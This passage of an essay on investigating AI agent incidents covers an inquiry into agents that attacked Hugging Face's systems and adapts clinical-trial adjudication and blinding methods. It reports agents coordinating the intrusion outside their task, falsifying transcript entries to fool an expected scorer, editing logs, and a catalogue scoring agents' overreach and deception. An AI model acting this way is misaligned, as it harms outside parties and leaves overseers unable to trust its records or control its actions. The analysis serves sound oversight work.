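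Three of the messages with an author but no matching action appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended, which suggests that those transcripts stop too early. Two came from one agent during a period that a restart had erased, and in its surviving reasoning the agent mentions finding messages it did not remember sending. METR therefore distinguishes the share of agents it had records for from the share of activity those records covered, and estimates the latter at a bit over 90 per cent. A separate calculation based on the restarts gave a loss of 7.5 per cent. The investigators lowered this to 3 or 4 per cent, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders cannot check the adjustment.

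The test would also have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, because both the choice of transcripts and the sample of messages depended on that board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully, and it knew that agents had also passed files through outside services.

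### What changed as the record grew

The investigators visited OpenAI three times, and their account changed each time. They began in late July with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries. During that visit they received about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. METR drew no confident conclusions in its first draft. After the second visit, it could sort the messages into types and better understood how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but it remained very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

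With the final set, the investigators could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and they found that they had misread the word "PHASEONE". They had thought the word, which appeared in many messages, meant a stage in a joint project. It was part of an agent's name, and usually referred to a successor that had adopted the same name and organised much of the work. METR estimates that this successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Knowing that the word referred to a coordinator is important for explaining how the attack came about.

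The final visit also revealed that some transcripts contained false entries. An earlier search for deception had missed them. The investigators found them partly because they had more data, but also because they followed up the earlier search's results and then searched specifically for tampering. When a later inquiry contradicts an earlier one, it is worth checking whether the investigators had more records or asked a better question.

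Some published findings still rest on the smaller sets. The investigators scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts to learn whether agents understood that the attack was outside their task, and found no agent that treated it as intended. Even if they scanned 30, the true share could be almost 10 per cent, because a sample of that size would miss a behaviour that common about one time in 20. METR tries to mark such findings in footnotes. Any finding from a growing record should be marked the same way, so that readers know which version it came from.

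### Putting events in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had received the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the other times by assuming that every step between two known times took equally long. If step *a* happened at time *t*ₐ and step *b* at time *t*_b, then step *k* between them gets

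*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ) × (*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

Suppose step 40 happened at 14:00 and step 60 at 14:10. Step 50 is halfway between them, so its estimated time is 14:05. But if the agent spent the first nine minutes on one slow test and completed the remaining steps in the last minute, step 50 happened after 14:09.

To check the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from the neighbouring times and compared the estimate with the known time. METR reports a median error of about 12 seconds over about 139,000 trials. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute of the known time, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes.

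This check overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the trials used only points with another known time on each side. OpenAI ran a harder check by looking up the true times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors, and METR expects some estimates to be wrong by hours near the ends of transcripts or in stretches with few known times.

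Errors of this size hardly affect an hourly activity chart, but they can reverse the order of two events. One apparent falsification was dated before the board where agents later shared the technique was created. The investigators suspect that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry was not a falsification. They also found at least three agents that seem to have falsified entries before the agent whose version spread, and say that inaccurate times may explain this too. A claim that one event came first is safe only if the interval between the two recorded times is larger than their combined error.

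In the case of the missing invoices, the script starts at 14:30 and the server recorded the deletion at 14:31, so a clock difference of a little over a minute between the two machines could change the verdict. The surviving trace shows the agent deleting a temporary table before 14:10, and the server's log should show the same command. If the trace records it at 14:06 and the server at 14:08, the server's clock is two minutes ahead of the agent's, and the invoices were deleted at 14:29 by the agent's clock. If the script's machine keeps the same time as the agent's, the script had not yet started and could not have deleted them.

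### When entries are false

At least 96 of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, which showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. The agents' written reasoning suggests a motive, since many expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had solved the task, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent.

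All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, so they probably did little to distort the account of the attack. But the count of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed several cases the investigators knew about from other work, including one by the agent that founded the board.

It is tempting to treat the absence of any subtler tampering as reassuring. How reassuring it is depends on how likely the search was to catch it. Let *r* be the probability, before the search, that a record contains subtle tampering, and *d* the chance that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

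*r*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *rd*).

If *r* is 10 per cent, a search that would catch nine in ten falsifications but finds none lowers the probability of falsification to about 1 per cent. If the search would catch only two in ten, the probability is still about 8 per cent. Investigators can measure *d* for clumsy falsifications by checking a sample by hand. It is probably low for skilful ones, since an agent that tampers well leaves little to find. Nobody can measure it for these because nobody has a collection of undetected cases.

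METR reasonably replies that the crude tests it saw were far from tampering that erases all evidence of itself. Agents trying to progress from one to the other would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and METR saw none. This argument is fairly strong for the days up to 13 July, when agents were openly sharing their methods and failures on the board. It is weaker for the following week, for which the investigators had no transcripts. By 19 July agents had gained access that made it much easier to edit or delete board entries, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July.

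The gaps in the record may also coincide with the tampering. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after a successful falsification, probably because the experiment crashed the agent's run. The investigators found weak circumstantial evidence that similar tests had led to some of the restarts, which erased recent activity. If that happened often, the missing 10 per cent or so of the record would contain a higher rate of tampering than the surviving 90, and assuming that the two parts are alike would underestimate the total.

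### Records held elsewhere

The best protection against agents tampering with logs is a record they cannot access. Agents in the incident commonly edited the logs inside their own containers, but METR explains that this did not affect the transcripts because a different mechanism produced them.

Another organisation's logs are even better evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its responders linked the two companies' investigations by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account on an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also come across the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Each match might have had an innocent explanation on its own, but together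 they left little doubt that both companies were investigating the same event. The responders could make the comparison because they had preserved the files before removing them from public view.

The attack log behind Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contained more than 17,000 recorded events. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face took these from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them to its own platform logs. The matching matters because agents with control of the sandbox might have altered its logs. Only actions that also appear in the platform logs have support from a second source.

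Such logs are much better evidence of actions than of motives. In the passage quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR's AI analysts labeled this as the main motive for around 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels closely, and 89 of the 100 agents showed at least some interest in solutions or transcripts. Hugging Face's inference was sensible from the outside, but the reasoning traces suggest a different main motive, and therefore a different lesson for designers of future tests.

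### An inventory for the case file

Before anyone interprets the evidence, an investigator should list the records that the case ought to have produced. The items in the first table are a starting point, and the investigator can add to them by going through every machine, account and person involved in the event. Each record then gets one of four marks:

- **Present** means that the whole record exists and nothing under suspicion could have changed it.
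- **Partial** means that some of it is missing, and the entry gives the limits of the gap.
- **Absent** means that nobody has a copy.
- **Doubtful** means that the record exists but someone or something under suspicion produced it or could have altered it.

The inventory should give the reason beside each mark, because the reason affects what reviewers may infer. A missing log is weak evidence of anything if it expired on schedule, but its absence is relevant to the case if somebody deleted it an hour after the customer complained. With some details added, the inventory for the missing invoices might look like this.

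| Expected record | Mark | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | Partial | The restart erased 14:10 to 14:50 | It cannot show whether the agent sent the command |
| Server's command log | Present | The shared account has no right to edit it | It establishes the command and the server's time, but not the sender |
| Connection records | Absent | Nobody had switched them on | Nobody can tell the account's users apart |
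| Approvals | Partial | Engineers sometimes approve steps aloud | A missing approval is weak evidence |
| Clean-up script's output | Absent | The script keeps none | Only its code and its schedule are available |
| Agent's report of success | Doubtful | It comes from the system under suspicion | Reviewers should give it no weight |
| Last night's backup | Present | Nobody has restored it yet | The permanent loss is still unknown |

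The investigator should date the inventory and issue a new version whenever another record turns up, such as the disk copy the hosting provider is looking for.

The company can also run a small version of the test used on the message board. It would check the trace for every command that the server logged from the shared account before 14:10 and after 14:50, when the trace is supposed to be complete. If a command is missing from the trace, either the trace has another gap or something other than the agent was using the account. If the clean-up script does not explain the command, somebody should ask the two engineers again whether they were disconnected that afternoon.

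## Blinded review by an independent committee

Once the inventory shows what the case file holds, someone has to rule on the incident, and the people closest to it are poorly placed to do so. Clinical trials therefore leave rulings on endpoints, the events a trial counts, to a committee of physicians who did not treat the patients. These physicians usually work blinded, meaning they are not told which treatment each patient received. Evidence from dozens of trials suggests that these committees often change the results very little and matter most when the people reporting the events knew which treatment each patient had received.

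### The procedure, step by step

A second review of the RECORD trial shows the whole procedure, including what happens when documents are missing. RECORD compared treatment that included rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, with a standard pair of older drugs in 4,447 patients from 2001 to 2008. It was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient was receiving. A 2007 analysis of other trials had linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks, and RECORD could not rule out that risk. A review for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also raised concern that the trial had missed or mishandled events. The FDA therefore required the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to commission the second review, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) carried out.

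A committee's rules should be set out in a charter before anyone reads a case. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) recommends that the charter define the events and state how staff will find cases, what each file will contain, which missing items make a case impossible to assess, and how votes become a decision. DCRI's workshop summary, *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021), adds the procedure for reaching a decision when the minimum data are missing. For the missing invoices, the minimum for deciding who sent the command might be the server's log plus either the agent's full trace or the connection records. The company has only the server's log, so under that charter reviewers could not settle the question yet.

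A committee can rule only on the cases that reach it. For the second review, DCRI wrote a program that searched RECORD's database for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke. Its staff then read the paper forms and also looked at reports that the trial's doctors had later deleted. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) reports that the program flagged 2,520 possible heart attacks and strokes and the staff found another 77. After they set aside duplicates and a few false leads, 1,896 remained for review.

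The committee confirmed only 256 of these, or about 14 per cent. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) report in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* that it found 22 heart attacks and strokes the original committee had not counted, and rejected ten the original committee had counted. The search took a lot of reading and led to only 32 changes, but without it nobody would have known that the number was so small. An AI company could do the equivalent by searching its server logs for every destructive command from an agent's account, whether or not a customer has complained.

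Sampling can reduce the committee's work. Seltzer and colleagues describe a scheme for cases in which the trial's doctor reported no heart attack but the database contains a hint of one. The committee might review the first 50 and then, depending on the results, only 10 per cent of the rest. Even if it found no heart attacks in the first 50, that would still be compatible with a true share of almost 6 per cent, so the committee shouldn't drop the later sample.

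**The case file and its redaction.** Staff assembled a file for each event, which for a heart attack would ideally include the hospital's discharge summary, heart tracings and blood tests. GlaxoSmithKline removed the patient's identity, the assigned drug and the names of all other drugs for lowering blood sugar, which could have revealed the assignment. DCRI's coordinators checked the files and blacked out anything the company had missed. This check protects against too little redaction but much less against too much, because a coordinator can't easily tell what a black bar covers. It would have been better for someone other than the manufacturer to do the redacting.

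Two physicians ruled on most events separately, and if they agreed, the ruling stood. If they disagreed, at least three physicians met and decided by consensus. If one reviewer requested and received a document, the other got it too. Seltzer and colleagues prefer to decide most cases by a majority of separate votes, because one forceful member can sway a meeting. They would keep discussion for cases where no majority forms or the charter requires consensus.

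The benefit of a second and third opinion depends on whether reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer errs on a share *e* of cases, independently of the others, and a third reviewer breaks ties. The final ruling is wrong if the first two are both wrong, or if they split and the third sides with the wrong one:

*e*² + 2*e*(1 − *e*) × *e* = 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

If *e* is 10 per cent, the panel errs on only 2.8 per cent of cases. But reviewers of an incomplete file are all missing the same evidence. If a missing log misleads all of them in 5 per cent of cases, adding reviewers cannot bring the error rate below 5 per cent. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) therefore recommends choosing the number and type of assessors for each trial, taking into account how often they are likely to err and how strongly their assessments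 are correlated.

DCRI asked the hospitals and clinics that had run the trial for missing documents, making up to two attempts for each request.

| | Deaths | Heart attacks and strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 127 | 70 |
| No reply | 43 | 31 |
| Reply that nothing more existed | 61 | 20 |
| New documents | 23 | 19 |
| Ruling changed | 7 | 2 |

Only about one request in five produced any documents. The trial had ended years earlier, some research groups had disbanded, and some countries' rules blocked access to records. Documents arrived for 23 deaths and changed the ruling in 7 of them, each time from an unknown cause to a known one. If the other 104 files were similar, the missing documents would have established the cause of about 30 more deaths. This estimate is rough because the clinics that replied may have kept better records than those that didn't.

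Seltzer and colleagues recommend ruling on events while a trial is still running, partly because documents are much harder to recover afterwards. Prompt rulings matter even more for AI incidents, so an AI company's charter should base its deadlines for requesting evidence on the shortest log-retention period among the parties that hold it.

When no document arrived, DCRI's reviewers ruled on the preponderance of the evidence they had, together with their clinical knowledge and experience. Seltzer and colleagues go further and treat the ability to decide on the charter's minimum data as an important qualification for a reviewer, because cases that nobody can evaluate weaken a trial's conclusions. That is reasonable advice for a trial, where some wrong rulings may do little damage to the overall comparison, but poor advice for a public finding that a particular agent deleted a customer's data.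 For such findings, the fallback ruling should be "undetermined", with a note of what the reviewers requested, from whom and when.

To check the committee's work, at least three DCRI physicians ruled again on a random sample of cases without seeing the first ruling. The charter required a sample of 5 per cent of cases or one more than the square root of the number of cases, whichever was larger. A company with 60 cases would have to recheck nine, because 5 per cent would be only three. In RECORD, the check of 100 heart attacks and strokes found one case in which the reviewers disagreed about the classification itself. The check of 25 deaths found two, both among the first ten. The committee had originally called both sudden cardiac deaths and changed them to unknown cause. Checking more of the early cases, as DCRI did, helps because reviewers are still learning to apply the definition.

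### Do committees change the answer?

Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues, pooled 47 randomised trials with 275,078 patients. In each trial, a committee and hospital assessors both judged the same subjective event. The reviewers calculated the treatment's odds ratio from each set of rulings and divided the hospital's figure by the committee's. For example, a hospital odds ratio of 0.60 and a committee odds ratio of 0.75 would give 0.80. A ratio below 1 means the hospital's rulings made the new treatment look better than the committee's did.

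| Who judged first, and how cases reached the committee | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 47 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Blinded hospital assessors | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Unblinded assessors; committee's cases found independently of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Unblinded assessors; committee ruled on the events they had identified | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

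On average, committees did not change the estimated effect of treatment. The three groups differed by more than chance would readily explain (*P* = 0.03), but neither unblinded group gave a clear result on its own, and one contains only two trials. The review concludes that committees may be most useful when hospital assessors are unblinded and the risk of misclassification is high. The results also suggest that it matters who selects the cases.

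A ratio of 1.00 means that the two sets of rulings lead to the same comparison between treatments, but both could still be inaccurate. Suppose one agent fails in 10 per cent of runs and another in 5 per cent, and blinded reviewers catch 90 per cent of failures and clear 98 per cent of sound runs for both. They will report failure rates of 10.8 and 6.4 per cent, which makes the first agent look 1.7 times as likely to fail as the second, although the true figure is 2. A second panel with the same error rates would report the same failure rates, so a review like Cochrane's would find perfect agreement between the panels.

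RECORD shows that the number of events can change while the comparison between treatments barely changes. The hazard ratios below divide the event rate with rosiglitazone by the rate with the older drugs, so a ratio above 1 means a higher event rate with rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Original: patients | Original: hazard ratio | Second review: patients | Second review: hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
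| Death from cardiovascular or unknown causes | 131 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 184 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
| Heart attack | 120 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 128 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 109 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 113 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
| Any of these | 319 | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 369 | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |

The number of deaths in the first row rose by 40 per cent, but the new hazard ratio would not change anyone's conclusion about the drug. The committees would, however, give very different answers about how often these patients died of heart disease. People studying AI incidents often want a similar rate for one system, or a verdict on one case, and Cochrane's reassuring average doesn't apply to either.

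The second review didn't settle the argument about RECORD. Before an FDA meeting on the review, NEJM (2013) predicted that it was unlikely to appease critics. Mahaffey and colleagues concede that their blinded committee could not correct for other biases from the open-label design, and that nobody knows how many events the trial's doctors never reported. The review added only 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the work, and the original trial's leaders helped to write the papers. The new heart-attack figures are still compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in risk to a 59 per cent increase.

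### Deaths of unknown cause

Most of the extra cardiovascular deaths in RECORD arose because the trial's rules counted a death of unknown cause as cardiovascular in the main analysis, and the second committee chose "unknown" more often. When a patient with cancer died after months without any medical record, the original committee tended to attribute the death to cancer. DCRI's physicians reasoned that people with cancer die of many other things, and called the cause unknown. They reclassified 17 deaths in this way, which were then counted as cardiovascular.

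DCRI's committee ruled on 314 deaths and judged 77 to be cardiovascular, 117 to have other causes and 120 to have no known cause. The convention treats deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular, so they made up about 61 per cent of that group. The reviewers thought that only 45.5 per cent of the deaths had enough information for a ruling by current standards, compared with 78.1 per cent of heart attacks and 94.3 per cent of strokes. When the statisticians used only the events with enough information, the combined hazard ratio was 1.01 rather than 0.97, a trivial change given the wide margins of error.

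This kind of convention is attractive in a safety study because it stops a dangerous drug from looking safe just because its records are incomplete. But it can also hide a real difference. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 runs. Reviewers find 20 failures by the first and 10 by the second, and each agent also has 30 undetermined cases. The first agent's proven failure rate is twice the second's. If the undetermined cases count as failures, the totals are 50 and 40, and the first agent's failure rate is only 1.25 times the second's.

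Counting undetermined cases as failures can also make one agent look less reliable only because its logs are worse. If both agents have 10 proven failures, but one has 10 undetermined cases and the other has 40 because of its worse logs, the reported rates will be 2 and 5 per cent. Counting undetermined cases as successes would make both rates 1 per cent, which favours the agent with worse logs. Any fixed rule will favour some agents over others, so the committee should report the number of undetermined cases separately and let the analysts estimate how many were failures.

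The charter also needs rules for situations that reviewers will meet repeatedly. The two RECORD committees used the same definitions and still disagreed on the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths they both judged, partly because they had no rule for what to conclude about a cancer patient with no recent records. The invoices case has a similar gap, because the clean-up script kept no output. One reviewer might assume that the script ran normally and touched only temporary tables, while another might call its behaviour unknown. Before either reviewer reads the file, the charter should specify how to treat a script that kept no output.

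### When a committee is worth having

A committee can sometimes change a trial's conclusion. At the workshop DCRI summarised, Chris O'Connor of the Inova Heart and Vascular Institute gave two examples from heart failure. He argued that the drug candesartan would probably have been approved for one form of the disease if the CHARM-Preserved trial had relied on the treating doctors' rulings. In PARAGON-HF, the tested drug's benefit became statistically significant once analysts included events that doctors had reported as well as those the committee had confirmed. He objected that committees can reduce the number of events and lack bedside information that never reached the file. Scott Solomon of Brigham and Women's Hospital replied that inconsistent rulings add noise, which makes real effects harder to detect.

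The arguments for and against a committee both have merit, and which is stronger depends on the event. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes*, suggest deciding trial by trial whether heart failure events need a committee. In open-label cancer trials, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local doctors and central reviewers differed slightly in their estimates of how long patients went without their cancer progressing, but it found no overestimation of how many tumours responded to treatment. The case for a committee was stronger in GLASSY, another open-label trial. Leonardi and Ferrario (2021), in *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee-Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY*, found that doctors and the committee generally agreed only weakly about types of bleeding.

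Seltzer and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb. They recommend committees for major heart events when the doctors running the trial aren't cardiologists, and think committees may be useful when the doctors know who received which treatment. They don't recommend them for blinded trials run by cardiologists. For trials run by non-cardiologists, they cite one in which hospitals and the committee disagreed almost half the time about whether a death was cardiovascular. That figure is unpublished and comes from a company that sells adjudication and employs the lead author.

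Most AI incidents seem closer to the situations where a committee helps. The engineers who report a failure usually know which model was involved, and they may have built or chosen it. They often know their system well but have never had to apply a formal definition of failure.

### How knowledge sways reviewers

Better evidence on blinding comes from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient could function. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36 per cent (ratio of odds ratios 0.64, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across trials, so knowing the treatment did not always push assessors in the same direction. The average bias is much clearer than any in Cochrane's unblinded groups, perhaps because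 the outcomes were more subjective and because most of Cochrane's unblinded trials let the unblinded assessors choose which cases the committee reviewed.

The bias arose even though unblinded assessors misclassified only a median of 3 per cent of patients per trial. A few slanted rulings can do a lot of damage when failures are rare. Suppose that an old and a new agent each complete 100 runs, and each fails in 10. A reviewer who expects the new agent to be better excuses three of its failures, and wrongly flags three of the old agent's sound runs. Only 6 of the 200 rulings, or 3 per cent, are wrong. But the new agent now has 7 failures and the old one 13, and the odds ratio falls from 1.0 to

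(7/93) / (13/87) ≈ 0.50.

The reviewer's six errors falsely make one agent's odds of failure appear to be half the other's. The comparison would still have been valid if the errors had been split evenly between the two agents.

Knowing how badly an event ended can also bias a judgement of the conduct that led to it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested this on 112 anaesthetists, who judged the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent, and showed each anaesthetist only one version. The share of ratings that judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the harm was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

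An AI company could run the same experiment on its own reviewers by taking 20 old case files and writing two endings for each, one in which a backup restored everything and one in which the data were permanently lost. If reviewers call the agent's conduct unauthorised more often when the data are lost, the difference measures their outcome bias and gives the company a good reason to hide the endings in future.

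### What to hide in an AI case

Blinding is meant to hide facts that can sway reviewers but are not evidence for the question they are answering. A fact can be irrelevant to one question and essential to the next, so what reviewers see has to change as they go through the case.

| What to hide | What it could distort | When reviewers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and developer | Whether ambiguous conduct looks like a fault | To check for known faults in that version, or to rerun it |
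| Experimental condition | Comparisons between conditions | If it changed what the agent had permission to do |
| Earlier verdicts, press reports and the reporter's theory | Every question | After the first ruling, to explain disagreements |
| Harm to the customer | Whether the agent's conduct was acceptable | To rate severity |

The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests show why the second row has an exception. To decide whether an agent in those tests went outside its permitted scope, a reviewer must know that the institute allowed internet access, because that access was part of the scope. The reviewer does not need to know that the institute had switched off the developers' safeguards.

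Hiding earlier verdicts from reviewers is the easiest place to start, because it takes little effort and loses nothing. Reviewers should also not see running totals for each model. An engineer who knows that one model already has nine failures this month will probably read the tenth file differently. Clinical trials give such totals to a separate data monitoring committee. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that this committee is often the only group with access to the unblinded results as they accumulate. Seltzer and colleagues advise against anyone sitting on both the monitoring committee and the committee that reviews cases.

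### Where blinding breaks down

A regular user may recognise a model from its phrasing, the way it lays out a plan or the tools it uses first. Sometimes the type of case is enough to identify the model. For example, a reviewer who guessed "Mythos 5" for every one of the institute's out-of-scope runs would be right nine times in ten.

Asking reviewers to guess the model after they have ruled tests whether the blinding worked. If half the files come from each of two models and the reviewers name the right one in 28 of 40 files, chance would produce a score that high less than 1 per cent of the time. A high score doesn't prove that the rulings were biased, because reviewers may guess the less reliable model whenever they see a bad failure, and often be right. It is therefore better to run the test on runs without failures, which don't offer that clue.

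**Redaction can remove evidence.** An editor could rewrite an agent's reasoning in neutral prose to disguise its style, but the exact words may matter. The line "drop the old invoices table" suggests a mistaken belief about which table was old, and a paraphrase might lose that. If someone blacks out every account name in the server log, reviewers can no longer see that the agent, the engineers and the script shared one account. Consistent labels, such as "Account 1" and "Model A", hide the identities but keep the connections between entries. The person who makes the substitutions should keep an unredacted copy and a list of every change, so that someone else can check whether any change removed evidence the reviewers needed.

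**A gap in a file can reveal which developer it came from.** If only one developer withholds its agents' written reasoning, every file without reasoning comes from that developer. A 40-minute gap after a restart may point just as clearly to one company's software. The committee could remove the reasoning from every file, but it would lose some of its best evidence about why agents acted. I suspect few committees would do this, and they probably shouldn't. A compromise is to have reviewers rule first on the parts that every file has, such as tool calls and server logs, and then rule again with whatever else exists. The difference between the two rulings shows how much depended on the material that could have revealed the source.

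**Questions of cause are harder to blind, and this is the biggest difference between a drug trial and an AI incident.** RECORD's reviewers had to decide whether a patient had a heart attack, not whether rosiglitazone had caused it. The trial tested that by comparing patients randomly assigned to different treatments. Reviewers of the missing invoices have one event and no comparison group, but must decide whether this agent caused it. To do so, they may need to know which faults have already been found in that version of the agent.

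They should also expect less agreement. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports that committees and hospital doctors agreed on 88 per cent of causes of death in one trial. In another, they agreed only 54 per cent of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a serious adverse event. Some of the gap arises because the scales had different numbers of categories, but agreement was also lower in the second trial on the adjusted measures.

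Reviewers cannot rate an incident's severity without knowing what harm it caused. The simplest solution is to have different reviewers rate severity, or have the same ones do so after they have written down their other rulings.

In the case of the missing invoices, the three outside engineers would first receive the server log, the surviving trace, the agent's instructions and the script's code, with neutral labels in place of the names. The file would say that a command deleted a live table, because that is part of the definition, but would leave out the customer's complaint and the state of the backup. Each engineer would write down the probability that the agent sent the command and the probability that nobody had approved it. They would then learn the model and version, check its known faults and record whether they had changed either probability. If an engineer went from 0.5 to 0.8 after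 seeing the developer's name, but couldn't point to a known fault that explained the change, the company would know not to rely on the revised number.

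## Rating severity when the harm is only partly known

Once the reviewers of the missing invoices have recorded their views on the cause, they can open the harm section of the file. That section contains little because nobody has restored the backup yet. The company must decide how urgently to act before it knows how much is permanently lost, so the reviewers need a rating they can give now and correct later.

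### Three meanings of severity

"Severity" can mean the harm that occurred, the harm that could plausibly have followed, or how far the system exceeded its permissions. These can differ widely within one incident. If an engineer approves deleting the wrong table, the customer loses data even though the agent had permission. If the agent steals an administrator's password to delete a table in a test copy, nobody loses anything, but the agent far exceeds its permissions. If it deletes a live table that an engineer happened to copy a minute earlier, the actual harm is small but the potential harm is large.

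Some scales mix harm that occurred with harm that nearly occurred. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older set of categories from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls harm "moderate" if people "were injured (but not killed) or nearly injured". A car that breaks a pedestrian's leg can therefore get the same grade as one that stops just in time. CSET's separate harm framework, by contrast, distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident*, the online version of the registry that Kumar and colleagues describe, also records what an agent could access separately from the harm that followed.

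Separate fields also help expose mistakes. In the older CSET coding of 100 incidents, eight have a recorded death. Only the grades "severe" and "critical" cover deaths, but based on the published counts, at most seven incidents can have either grade. At least one fatal incident must therefore be graded lower or "unclear".

### METR's scale for overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case on overreach and deception rather than harm. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples of overreach such as breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment), circumventing safeguards and acquiring resources the agent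 was not meant to have. Its examples of deception include lying to users, discouraging them from investigating, erasing evidence and choosing the approach least likely to get caught.

Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Appendix D of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* contains the full rubric, the grader's prompts and the score for each incident.

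This scale lets a rater grade an incident that harmed nobody, and the tier shows a company what kind of oversight it would need. It is much less useful to a customer who wants to know how much damage an agent did, because an agent can wipe a database using permissions it already has, without subverting any security. The word "knowingly" also makes the overreach score depend on evidence that investigators often lack. If the agent deleted the invoices table because it mistook it for a set of duplicates, the deletion was a large departure from the request but not a knowing one, and the lost trace might have shown whether the agent made that mistake.

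The catalogue listed 44 incidents in June 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number after the July attack.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

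Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. We can't infer from these proportions how agents usually behave. For instance, METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue. But an incident is less likely to be catalogued if the agent erased the evidence, and METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

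METR states that many public accounts contain very little information, which makes the incidents harder to grade and interpret. A score based on one paragraph in a system card should have a wider margin of error than one based on a full transcript. The model that graded the incidents may also make errors, and seven of the incidents involve that same model.

### MIT's grades of harm

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade harm from the reports in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes an export from 10 June 2026 that covers 1,498 incidents, with grades from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. The tracker now has 13 categories,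 including psychological harm, and five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

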